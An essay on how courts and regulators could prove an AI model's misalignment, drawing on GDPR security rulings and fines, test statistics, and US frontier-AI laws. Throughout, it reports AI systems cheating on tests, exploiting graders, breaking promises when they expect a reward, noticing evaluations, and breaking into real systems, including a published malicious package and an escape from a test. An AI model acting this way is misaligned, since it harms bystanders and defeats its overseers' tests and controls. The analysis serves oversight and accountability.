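In July 2019, the media reported that hackers had broken into the computer system of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and that personal data from it had appeared online. The attack affected more than six million people, and several hundred of them sued. One, identified as VB, asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone might use her data to blackmail, assault or kidnap her. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had failed to take security measures. She appealed, and Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the GDPR.

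In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), case C-340/21, the Court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that an organisation's measures were inadequate. The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, rather than the elimination of risk. The judges added that a duty to demonstrate appropriate measures would make no sense if organisations had to prevent every breach. *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), a note in a data protection journal, describes the judgment as the first specifically on those requirements.

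A national court must examine an organisation's security measures in two stages. It first identifies the risks, including how likely and how serious they are, and then asks whether the measures were appropriate to them. The organisation has some discretion in choosing its measures, but the court cannot simply accept its stated intentions. It must look at what the measures were, how the organisation applied them, and their practical effects on security.

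The Court of Justice also held that in a claim for damages, the organisation has to prove that its measures were appropriate. It reasoned that organisations have a stronger incentive to prevent violations if they know they will have to justify their precautions, and that victims would rarely get compensation if they had to prove what was wrong with somebody else's computer system. The fact that criminals carried out the attack does not by itself free the organisation from liability. It must prove that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

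National courts must not require an expert's report in every case, since other evidence, such as a recent inspection by an independent authority, may be enough. They also must not automatically conclude from a favourable report that the measures were appropriate. Under the same approach, an AI developer could not win just by producing an outside expert's certificate that its model was aligned.

Fear of misuse can count as damage, but VB still had to satisfy the Bulgarian court that her fear was well founded.

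Suppose an alignment law worked the same way, and a debtor sued the developer of the invoice agent after paying money in response to a forged court summons. The forgery alone would not prove a breach, but the developer would have to show that its precautions were appropriate, for example with evidence of a filter that held back official-looking documents. The debtor would not need to know anything about how the agent worked. If the logs showed that employees had switched the filter off whenever it slowed the agent down, the developer would probably lose, because the court would consider how it had applied the filter.

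### Whether the burden extends to fines

The Court's formal answer covers only claims for damages, but the judges derived the burden of proof from Articles 5, 24 and 32, which they said contain "a rule of general application". None of those articles is specifically about compensation, so an authority could argue that a company contesting a fine must also prove its measures were appropriate. The Court's reasoning about incentives supports this argument, but its concern for victims seeking compensation does not. A company facing a fine of several hundred million euros would reply that the fine is a punishment, so the presumption of innocence requires the authority to prove its case. The judgment does not decide who is right, and British courts do not have to follow it because Britain had left the EU before it was issued.

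In *Doorstep Dispensaree Ltd v the Information Commissioner* (2023), the UK's Upper Tribunal held that a tribunal hearing an appeal against a data protection fine should decide disputed facts on the civil standard of proof, not the criminal one. This lower standard helps a regulator, but the regulator must still put forward a case.

An authority can avoid some of the difficulty by punishing a company for lacking evidence of compliance. In March 2022, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €17 million under Articles 5(2) and 24 after examining twelve data breaches. It found that the company lacked measures that would let it readily demonstrate how it protected users' data. An AI regulator with the same power could fine a developer that had no evidence its model was safe, without proving that the model was misaligned.

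### Five security fines

Before fining a company, the ICO sends it a notice of the proposed amount and considers its reply. The company can then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which reconsiders the whole case on the evidence instead of asking only whether the ICO acted reasonably. According to Cornerstone Barristers' *First-tier Tribunal reduces DPA 2018 monetary penalty by 2/3rds* (2021), the tribunal cut a pharmacy's fine from £275,000 to £92,000 on such an appeal. The cases below include four from Britain and one from Germany.

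| Company | Fine proposed | Fine imposed | Amount after any appeal | Main failings found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Airways | £183.39 million | £20 million | £20 million | Weak control of access, too little testing, passwords stored as readable text |
| Marriott | £99.2 million | £18.4 million | £18.4 million | Poor monitoring of powerful accounts and databases |
| 1&1 | None published | €9.55 million | €900,000 | Weak identity checks on callers |
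| DSG Retail | £500,000 | £500,000 | £250,000, but the case has gone back to the tribunal | Incomplete software update, poor password management |
| Capita | £45 million | £14 million | £14 million (settled) | Poor control of administrator accounts, slow response to alerts |

The proposed fines were poor predictors of the final ones, and some of the reductions were unrelated to proof. According to *Information Commissioner fines British Airways plc £20 million*, a note by the law firm Bird & Bird, the airline's fine would have been £30 million, but the ICO took off 20% for mitigating factors, such as later security improvements, and another £4 million because of the pandemic. Marriott's proposed fine, reported in Doyle Clayton's *British Airways receive £20million fine for data breach*, also fell by more than four-fifths.

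A German data protection authority fined the telecoms company 1&1 for letting callers obtain a customer's account information by giving the customer's name and date of birth. In 2020 a court in Bonn agreed that this breached the open-ended duty to take appropriate measures, but it cut the fine by about 90% because it considered the original amount disproportionate.

### What DSG's tribunal would and would not accept

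The most detailed British ruling on what counts as appropriate security involved DSG, which owned the electronics chain Currys PC World. From July 2017 to April 2018, attackers ran malicious software on about 5,300 tills and copied details of about 5.6 million payment cards. They also accessed other customer records, and ICO (2026) reports that at least 14 million people were affected. The ICO listed ten failings and fined DSG £500,000, the maximum under the Data Protection Act 1998, which still applied.

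The hearing in *DSG Retail Limited v The Information Commissioner* (2023) lasted seven days and involved 7,036 pages of documents. By the end, the ICO had dropped one allegation and narrowed several others, and the First-tier Tribunal rejected most of the rest. The tribunal refused to judge DSG with hindsight, and held that fixes made after the attack did not show that lacking them earlier was a breach. It also held that DSG's failure to meet the payment card industry's security standard did not prove a breach, because a company could miss that standard and still have appropriate measures.

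Much of the First-tier Tribunal's decision depended on whether DSG had considered a risk. DSG ran outdated software on its tills, for example, but it had consulted an outside security firm and taken steps to limit the danger. The tribunal accepted this as a judgment DSG was entitled to make. It also accepted expert evidence that few companies separated their networks the way the ICO wanted, because doing so was complex and expensive. The tribunal suggested that the ICO might have benefited from outside experts.

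The ICO had also inferred from a test of two tills that DSG's firewalls did not run properly. The judges thought it more likely that somebody had turned off functions such as firewalls for the test. A regulator that tests an AI model under artificial conditions could make the same mistake.

Only the allegations about software updates and passwords succeeded. Microsoft had released a critical update in 2014 that also required deleting old administrator passwords, which DSG had not finished doing. Security testers hired by DSG warned about this in May 2017, and another test found the same problem the following year. There was no evidence that DSG had assessed the risk or decided to accept it. The attackers very probably used one of the passwords. The tribunal treated DSG's failure as a serious breach but halved the fine because it had upheld only a small part of the original case.

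DSG appealed again, arguing that most of the stolen card details were not personal data in the thieves' hands because the thieves could not tell whose they were. The Upper Tribunal agreed, but the Court of Appeal overturned that decision in February 2026, according to a summary of *DSG Retail Ltd v The Information Commissioner* (2026). The court held that a company must protect data if it can identify the people concerned, even if the attacker cannot. Otherwise, companies would have no duty to guard against ransomware, which can harm people by locking up their data even when the attacker doesn't know who they are.

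The Court of Appeal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal nearly eight years after the attack ended. In *DSG v ICO* (2026), a note published the month of the ruling, the law firm Mishcon de Reya thought a further appeal to the Supreme Court quite possible. Another law firm, Slaughter and May, wrote in *Identifiability in controllers' hands is key outcome of the DSG Retail appeal* that the court's reasoning would apply equally under the UK GDPR, the version of the GDPR that Britain kept after leaving the EU.

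### Fifty-eight hours at Capita

Capita, which runs pension schemes and other services for hundreds of organisations, had a much weaker defence. In March 2023, an employee unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. Capita's systems raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes, but the company took 58 hours to isolate the device, against its own target response time of one hour. According to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), hackers took nearly a terabyte of data on 6.6 million people, including pension and criminal records.

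The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) names precautions that Capita should have taken. In 2018, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had recommended dividing administrator accounts into tiers, so that an intruder who took over one account could not control the whole network. Capita had not done this, although people had flagged the weakness at least three times. It had also been missing its response targets since at least September 2022, and the team that handled alerts was understaffed. After the attack, Capita more than doubled the number of analysts on each shift. The ICO took this as evidence that Capita could have afforded more staff earlier, a more limited use of hindsight than the one DSG's tribunal rejected.

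Capita admitted the breach but challenged the fine on grounds of legal certainty. The ICO published its current guidance on fines a year after the attack, and Capita argued that the previous policy was too vague for companies to understand how the ICO would use its powers. The ICO replied that the law itself had listed the relevant factors since 2018. HSF Kramer's *ICO fines Capita £14m for data breaches* puts the ICO's starting point for the fine at £58 million. Capita settled for £14 million and agreed not to appeal, so no court assessed its argument.

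### What the totals can show

Lists of fines do not show how often authorities succeed in such cases. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *British Airways* entry ranks the airline's fine 28th out of 3,059, but that total covers every kind of GDPR violation, not only poor security. Only 28 of those fines came from the United Kingdom. The tracker labels security cases as "insufficient technical and organisational measures to ensure information security", but counting them would give only a rough estimate.

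One attack can produce several entries. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Capita Pension Solutions Limited* entry, for instance, covers only the £6 million owed by a subsidiary, and Capita's parent company owed the other £8 million. DSG's fine falls outside the GDPR because the ICO imposed it under the older Act. Authorities do not publish every fine, and a list of fines leaves out investigations that ended without one. Adding up the amounts is even less informative, because a few very large fines can dominate the total and a court may later reduce them.

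### Whether alignment has similar evidence

The authorities in these cases relied mainly on the absence of basic controls, warnings the companies had ignored, the companies' own policies, and published guidance. All four would be useful to an AI regulator, but some much more than others.

Ignoring warnings about an AI system has the closest counterpart in data protection law. If a developer's testers report that a model falsifies its activity log, and the developer releases it without assessing the danger, a regulator can prove this from emails and test reports. The DSG decision suggests that the developer's reasons would matter. A developer that had investigated the report, taken outside advice and restricted the model's access might persuade a court that its judgment was defensible. This would be much harder without any record of a decision.

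A developer's own policies could also be strong evidence, especially now that some laws require developers to publish safety frameworks. But developers choose what to promise. If Capita had given itself three days to respond to an alert, its 58-hour response would have met that target, and the ICO would have had to rely more heavily on outside standards. An AI regulator would need such standards too, because otherwise the developers with the strictest policies would be the easiest to punish.

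Published guidance on AI, including the EU's code of practice, is less definite than the advice to Capita, which described an arrangement of accounts that an engineer could build and an inspector could check. Guidance on AI can recommend testing a model for dangerous tendencies, but it cannot specify a training method that reliably removes them.

Only some basic data security measures have a clear equivalent for AI alignment. WiredGov's *ICO fines British Airways £20m for data breach*, which reproduces the regulator's press release, lists measures the airline could have used, such as giving employees access only to what they needed and requiring more than a password to log in. According to the regulator, none would have been excessively expensive or technically difficult, and some were available in the Microsoft operating system the airline already used. Access limits transfer easily to AI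 agents. A developer can stop an invoice agent from sending legal documents or opening files it does not need. Software updates are harder to copy. Engineers usually know which weakness a Microsoft security update repairs and can check whether a company has installed it, but no comparable update exists for an AI system's tendency to deceive.

Security breaches are also easier to recognise than misalignment. Stolen records turn up on the internet, or a company finds its files locked and a ransom demand on the screen. Discovery can still be slow, as when DSG learned of its attack from three tip-offs about nine months after it began. Investigators never found out how the attackers first got in, but after they had looked, nobody disputed that an attack had taken place. Some misalignment is equally obvious, such as a forged summons. But if a model subtly weakened a company's software, the company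 might mistake the sabotage for an ordinary bug, and no outsider would have any reason to send a tip-off.

### The GDPR's wording applied to AI

A legislature could adapt the GDPR's approach as follows: "A developer shall take appropriate technical and organisational measures against the risk that its AI model harms people by acting contrary to its users' instructions or the law, and shall be able to demonstrate that those measures are appropriate."

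This would probably work for the invoice agent. The developer would have a strong reason to keep records, because without them it could have to pay damages even if it had been careful.

If a model might sabotage its users' work in unpredictable ways, the clause would have the same problem as Britain's workplace duty, because the developer could not prove what effect its alignment training had. The developer could then lose every damages claim that followed an act of sabotage, which would bring the duty of conduct close to a duty of result, even though a breach is not supposed to prove that the measures were inadequate.

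The developer's best defence would be that "appropriate" takes account of the state of the art and the cost, so it need only show that it used the best methods reasonably available. That defence would be weak if the developer knew its training might not work and still gave the model unsupervised control of a hospital's computers.

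## What tests can show about a model's alignment

A developer that has to show its alignment training worked, or a regulator that has to show it didn't, needs evidence about how the model behaves. The obvious way to get it is to test the model on thousands of tasks and count how often it does something that its users did not want or that the law forbids. How much the results prove depends a great deal on whether the model fails.

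### A test with no failures

Suppose testers run the invoice agent through 3,000 simulated cases and it never forges a document. It may still forge one occasionally. If it did so in one case in 1,000, the chance of seeing no forgeries in 3,000 cases would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. At a higher rate, the chance would be smaller, so the testers can state with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in 1,000.

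The same reasoning works for any number of trials. If the failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a value of p very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound looks much less comfortable once a model has many users:

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
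|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

A civil court might accept less than 95% confidence, but even at 50%, the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials is about 0.7/n. A model that passed 3,000 trials could still fail some 230,000 times in a billion uses. The regulator can't use the result either, because it is only an upper bound and the true rate may be zero. The side that has to prove the rate would therefore lose, whether that is the developer or the regulator.

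The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the way customers use the model. If the 3,000 trials are 30 scenarios run 100 times each, they reveal a lot about those 30 scenarios. For a scenario outside the test, the relevant number of trials is closer to 30, and the bound is about 10%. A test on small businesses' unpaid invoices puts no limit on how often the agent would misbehave if a hospital used it to collect unpaid bills from patients.

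### Counting failures

A test proves much more when the model fails it than when it passes. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured how often models cheated in cybersecurity tests that required them to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated system. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. The Decoder reports that all five models tried to cheat without being prompted to. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs.

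If those runs were independent, GPT-5.4's true rate in tests of this kind is probably between 11% and 17%. A regulator could therefore prove, even to the criminal standard, that the model sometimes broke explicit rules. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor that read the records may have missed some cases.

Cheating can also inflate a model's score on tests meant to measure something else. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, searched its own logs and found runs in which models had obtained the solution improperly or exploited flaws in the scoring. A regulator that looked only at the final scores would have counted these runs as successes.

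A regulator could use the gap between the best and worst models in the British tests to argue that a lower rate was achievable. But a low cheating rate does not make a model aligned, since even one that never cheats may flatter its users or give dangerous advice. The rates may also be higher than in ordinary use, because people who design such tests look for situations in which a model is likely to misbehave. A legislature could set a pass mark, as China has for chatbots' answers, but the British figures do not show what it should be.

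### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that its models notice tests more often than the company believes. Running more trials does not solve this problem, because even three billion runs without misbehaviour would reveal little about real use if the model recognised all of them as tests.

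Training can cause a related problem. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer hopes the model will learn to do what people want, but it may instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that these two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things, so a good score on an alignment test cannot show which kind a model is.

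Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate the two. They made two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 model from late in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

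The copy trained to expect a reward for finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, and the other copy did so 9% of the time. For copies of a version from earlier in the same training run, the figures were 40% and 24%. Between the two versions, the model had become much more sensitive to what it expected the grader to reward.

This is good evidence of a disposition, because the two copies differed only in the documents they were trained on. It does not establish that the o3 sold to customers behaved the same way, because the copies were intermediate versions without safety training. The trend was also stronger on some tasks than on others.

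Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a tendency that varies in degree and depends on the situation, so a model may have it in one kind of task and not in another. A regulator's accusations should be similarly specific. It might be able to prove that a model breaks promises in coding tasks when it expects a reward for finishing them, which is much narrower than proving that the model is misaligned. Even for that narrower claim, it would need access to the model to retrain copies. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, but an ordinary claimant would probably struggle to get it.

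### An outside review of a developer's argument

Developers also combine tests with other evidence. Anthropic's risk report argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that known misalignment does little expected harm, and that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour. It gives four reasons for the last claim, two of which, taken alone, support only the conclusion that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can together make a strong case, but only if they do not all depend on the same mistaken assumption.

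METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

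The reason a model's risk was low would matter to a court as much as the conclusion that it was low. Under a duty to prevent serious harm, a developer could rely on evidence that its model was too weak to cause a catastrophe. That would be no defence under the example duty, because a weak model can still be misaligned. The evidence would also go out of date as soon as the developer released a more capable model.

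The review has limits as evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A regulator should prefer an expert whose findings the developer cannot block.

In an earlier review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) accepted that the risk was very low, although it considered several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak. It relied partly on weeks of use without a major incident. Five months later, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outsiders' systems during a test in January. Customers never used that version, so the discovery does not refute METR's conclusion, but the absence of known incidents is weak evidence if even the developer can overlook one for seven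 months.

### Four break-ins

The January incident was one of four in which Anthropic's models attacked real systems. Anthropic disclosed the first three in July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and added the fourth in a longer assessment in September. Each model had been asked to break into a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

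In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all run by security companies that scan new software. One system leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter a real company's database.

These acts would be easy to prove, because Anthropic has a record of everything the model did and the package was briefly public. Anthropic did not want a model to break into a bystander's database, and neither did the company that built the test or the public, so the act went against human intent, on almost any reading of that phrase.

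A developer accused of a breach would answer that the model had made an understandable mistake. The model had been told that it was in a simulation, and it repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was. Anthropic took a similar position at first. TechSpot quotes the company calling the incidents a "failure of operational security". According to a critic's list reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the company also told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later retreated from this.

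The developer could add that the models ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have and never pursued anything beyond the assigned task. The July incidents involved only six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had warned against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*.

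### Running the incident again

Anthropic could return its models to nearly the same situation repeatedly, which an accident investigator cannot do with a driver. It restarted them from chosen points in the record, sometimes after editing the evidence available to them, and counted how often they continued the attack.

Anthropic added signs that the internet was real just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, much as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Anthropic also showed individual pieces of evidence from the incident to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of the pieces as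 coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions.

These results badly weaken the defence that the model made an honest mistake. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and it regretted relying so heavily in July on what its models wrote about their own beliefs.

Claude Opus 4.7 has a better defence. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional company's name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The third model, an internal research system, stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on. A single run can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is.

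In simulated reruns of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rate across the original 141,006 runs was only one in 23,500, presumably because most of them never put a model in a similar situation. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such an action in about 30% of their reruns. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true.

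Anthropic was less successful at establishing what Mythos 5 knew or why it behaved as it did. Asking the model was unreliable, since it acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions but in 27% when told that its answer was private. Tools for interpreting its internal activity gave only weak evidence that its statements differed from its internal state. Anthropic found no single root cause in its training. The tests before release had given no warning either, because none had combined a task that had no permitted solution with a setting that showed signs of being both real and simulated.

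A court could find that the model had done something misaligned without knowing the root cause. It would need to know the cause if the regulator blamed a particular training mistake. Misconfiguration might not be available as an excuse for what happened in a British government test mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where it took unauthorised actions.

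### Whether alignment is undecidable

A more theoretical objection is that no test or investigation could ever settle whether a model is aligned, because alignment is mathematically undecidable. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether the program will eventually stop.

The same limit applies to misbehaviour. Suppose a checker could always determine correctly whether any given program would ever forge a summons. If a program that forges nothing is given an added instruction to forge a summons when it finishes, the new program will forge one if and only if the original program finishes. The checker could therefore solve Turing's problem, which is impossible, so no such checker can exist. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every property of what programs compute, provided that some programs have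 the property and others lack it. Any precise definition of alignment in terms of a program's behaviour would presumably describe such a property.

The proof is sound, but it rules out only a procedure that works for every possible program. It is still possible to prove things about a particular program, for example that one which only prints the date and then stops will never forge a summons.

An AI model that limits the length of both requests and answers can also, in principle, be checked on every possible request, but there are too many to check in practice. If a model reads text as fragments drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^4,699 possible requests that are 1,000 fragments long. This obstacle would remain even if Turing's theorem were false.

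Courts decide specific questions, such as whether a driver was careless on a particular evening, using the evidence the parties bring, and they accept that they will sometimes be wrong. A judge in an alignment case would likewise need enough evidence about one system to meet the required standard of proof, rather than a procedure that works for every system. Undecidability is a better argument against a law that required a single official test that could certify every model with certainty.

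### What a regulator could plead

In a case against the developer of the invoice agent, the regulator's safest claim would be that the agent forged a particular summons on a particular day. The regulator could prove this with the document and the agent's log. Such evidence can often prove specific misaligned acts, though subtle sabotage is harder to recognise.

To justify withdrawing the agent from sale, the regulator might need to prove the broader claim that the agent tends to forge summonses when debtors refuse to pay, since a single forgery could be a freak event. The regulator would have to obtain the version in use at the time and run it in realistic cases of refusal. If the agent forged a summons in 90 of 400 independent runs, its true rate in such cases would probably be between 18% and 27%. The developer's experts would argue, sometimes successfully, that the cases were unrealistic.

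Nobody can yet prove that a capable general-purpose model has no serious misalignment. A law that required such proof before release would in effect ban these models if officials applied it literally. Officials would more probably accept clean test results and record the model as aligned, and the developer would later cite their approval in its defence.

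## Duties whose breach can be proved without measuring alignment

Legislators can avoid much of this difficulty by not asking courts to decide whether a model is aligned. They can require developers to publish and follow safety plans, justify their precautions when officials ask, prove a model is safe before releasing it, or pay for the harm it does.

A hypothetical case shows how these duties differ. A company has its new coding model write 2,000 test programs and finds that the model hid a security weakness in three of them. Nobody knows why. The company trains the model further, finds no weakness in another 2,000 programs, and releases it. A year later, no customer has noticed anything wrong. But the second test shows, with 95% confidence, only that the model sabotages fewer than about 1,500 programs in every million, so it could still be sabotaging some.

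### Publishing a safety framework and following it

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
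|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Mostly January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

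The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes. New York cut its maximum from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California also cut its maximum from $10 million, according to the State Assembly's analysis of SB 53.

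These laws address catastrophic risk. California's definition, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm from the invoice agent's forged summonses would fall far below these thresholds. The coding model might qualify, because a hidden weakness in widely used software could cause more than $1 billion in damage.

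Suppose the coding company's framework promises that an outside laboratory will examine any model that sabotages a user's work during testing. The regulator would check this promise against the company's published transparency report for the model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), that report must give the results of the company's risk assessments and disclose any involvement of outside evaluators. If the report lists no laboratory, and the company's test records show the three sabotaged programs, the regulator has most of its case without expert testimony about alignment.

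The company would probably answer that "sabotage" in its framework meant deliberate sabotage, and that the three weaknesses were ordinary bugs. This could be hard to settle, since nobody knows why the model wrote them. The company would not have this defence if its framework had instead promised an outside examination after "any hidden security weakness".

Suppose the report also states that "our tests found no sign of sabotage". California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The company would point out that the statement was true of the version it released. It could also rely on an exception for good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances (DLA Piper, 2025). An email in which a manager told staff to leave out the first test would seriously weaken that defence.

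### The accusations against OpenAI

No prosecution for breaching SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. But the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has accused OpenAI of at least three breaches in 2026, and OpenAI says it has complied.

The first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI gave the model that rating but apparently released it without the safeguards. The company replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group,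 had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of independence and relied on substitute tests. So the dispute depended partly on a property of the model that nobody could measure well, which this kind of law is supposed to avoid. A developer can reintroduce the measurement problem by making its promises conditional on such a property.

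A later accusation would be easier to prove. In May, OpenAI published a new framework under which it would place each model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the safety reports for three subsequent releases, including GPT-6 Astra. Anyone can check this by reading the reports. OpenAI answered that its older framework, which it used for these models, remained the foundation of its approach. According to the Midas Project, the older framework does not include an assessment of loss of control.

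In court, OpenAI might add that it had promised to assign tiers but not to publish them. The attorney general could then demand the internal assessments. If there were none, OpenAI would have broken its own framework. Otherwise, the dispute would be about whether the law required OpenAI to publish the results.

### What developers do not have to report

Legislators could also require developers to report dangerous behaviour, but California's list of reportable incidents is narrow. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Assembly's analysis confirms that legislators deliberately limited some categories to incidents that cause harm.

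The limit mattered within seven months, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face. The state judged that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, regrets that it was narrower than SB 1047, his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

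One category requires no injury. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. New York has the same category, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This is the closest these laws come to a duty to report misalignment itself. But it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, where developers are most likely to notice it. The coding company would not have to report its three sabotaged programs if it found them in such a test.

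### Whether the laws reward modest promises

A developer that sets itself a loose limit can comply with it while selling a far worse model than a competitor that breaks its own strict limit. Forlini quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, who pointed out that SB 53 lets companies write their own rules and only requires them to follow those rules.

The ban on false statements may have a similar effect. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises the objection that companies will avoid talking about catastrophic risk because silence is safer. The good-faith exception reduces that danger for an honest company. Companies also cannot stay entirely silent, because they must publish assessment results with each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, California also requires developers to summarize the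 risks from models they use internally.

Illinois's audits would only partly help. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes them as compliance audits, so an auditor would probably notice if a developer broke its commitments but would have no reason to object if those commitments were weak. Still, an independent auditor who sees the test records is much more likely to catch a breach than an outsider comparing published documents. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats this shift towards independent verification as the law's main innovation.

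The objection is strong enough that a legislature should set minimum contents for a framework. It could require every developer to test for sabotage, state a numerical limit, explain it, and wait 60 days before relaxing it. Regulators might do some of this without new legislation. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new office in New York's financial regulator can make rules, though its powers may not extend to a developer's choice of limits. The EU's code of practice already requires a framework to be "state of the art", which officials could cite against a weak one.

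### Asking the developer for proof

Three proposals in Congress in 2026 would have given federal officials more direct powers. They differ mainly in who has to persuade whom.

In September, senators were negotiating a bill whose text they had not published. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge its decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

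If the secretary asked the coding company for proof, it would hand over both sets of tests and the records of its further training. A company that had no such records, or could not explain why it had accepted the second result, would immediately struggle to show that it had complied. The coding company could reasonably answer that it had found a problem, worked on it and checked the result. The secretary's experts might reply that the model could have learned to recognise the tests, and the company could not rule that out.

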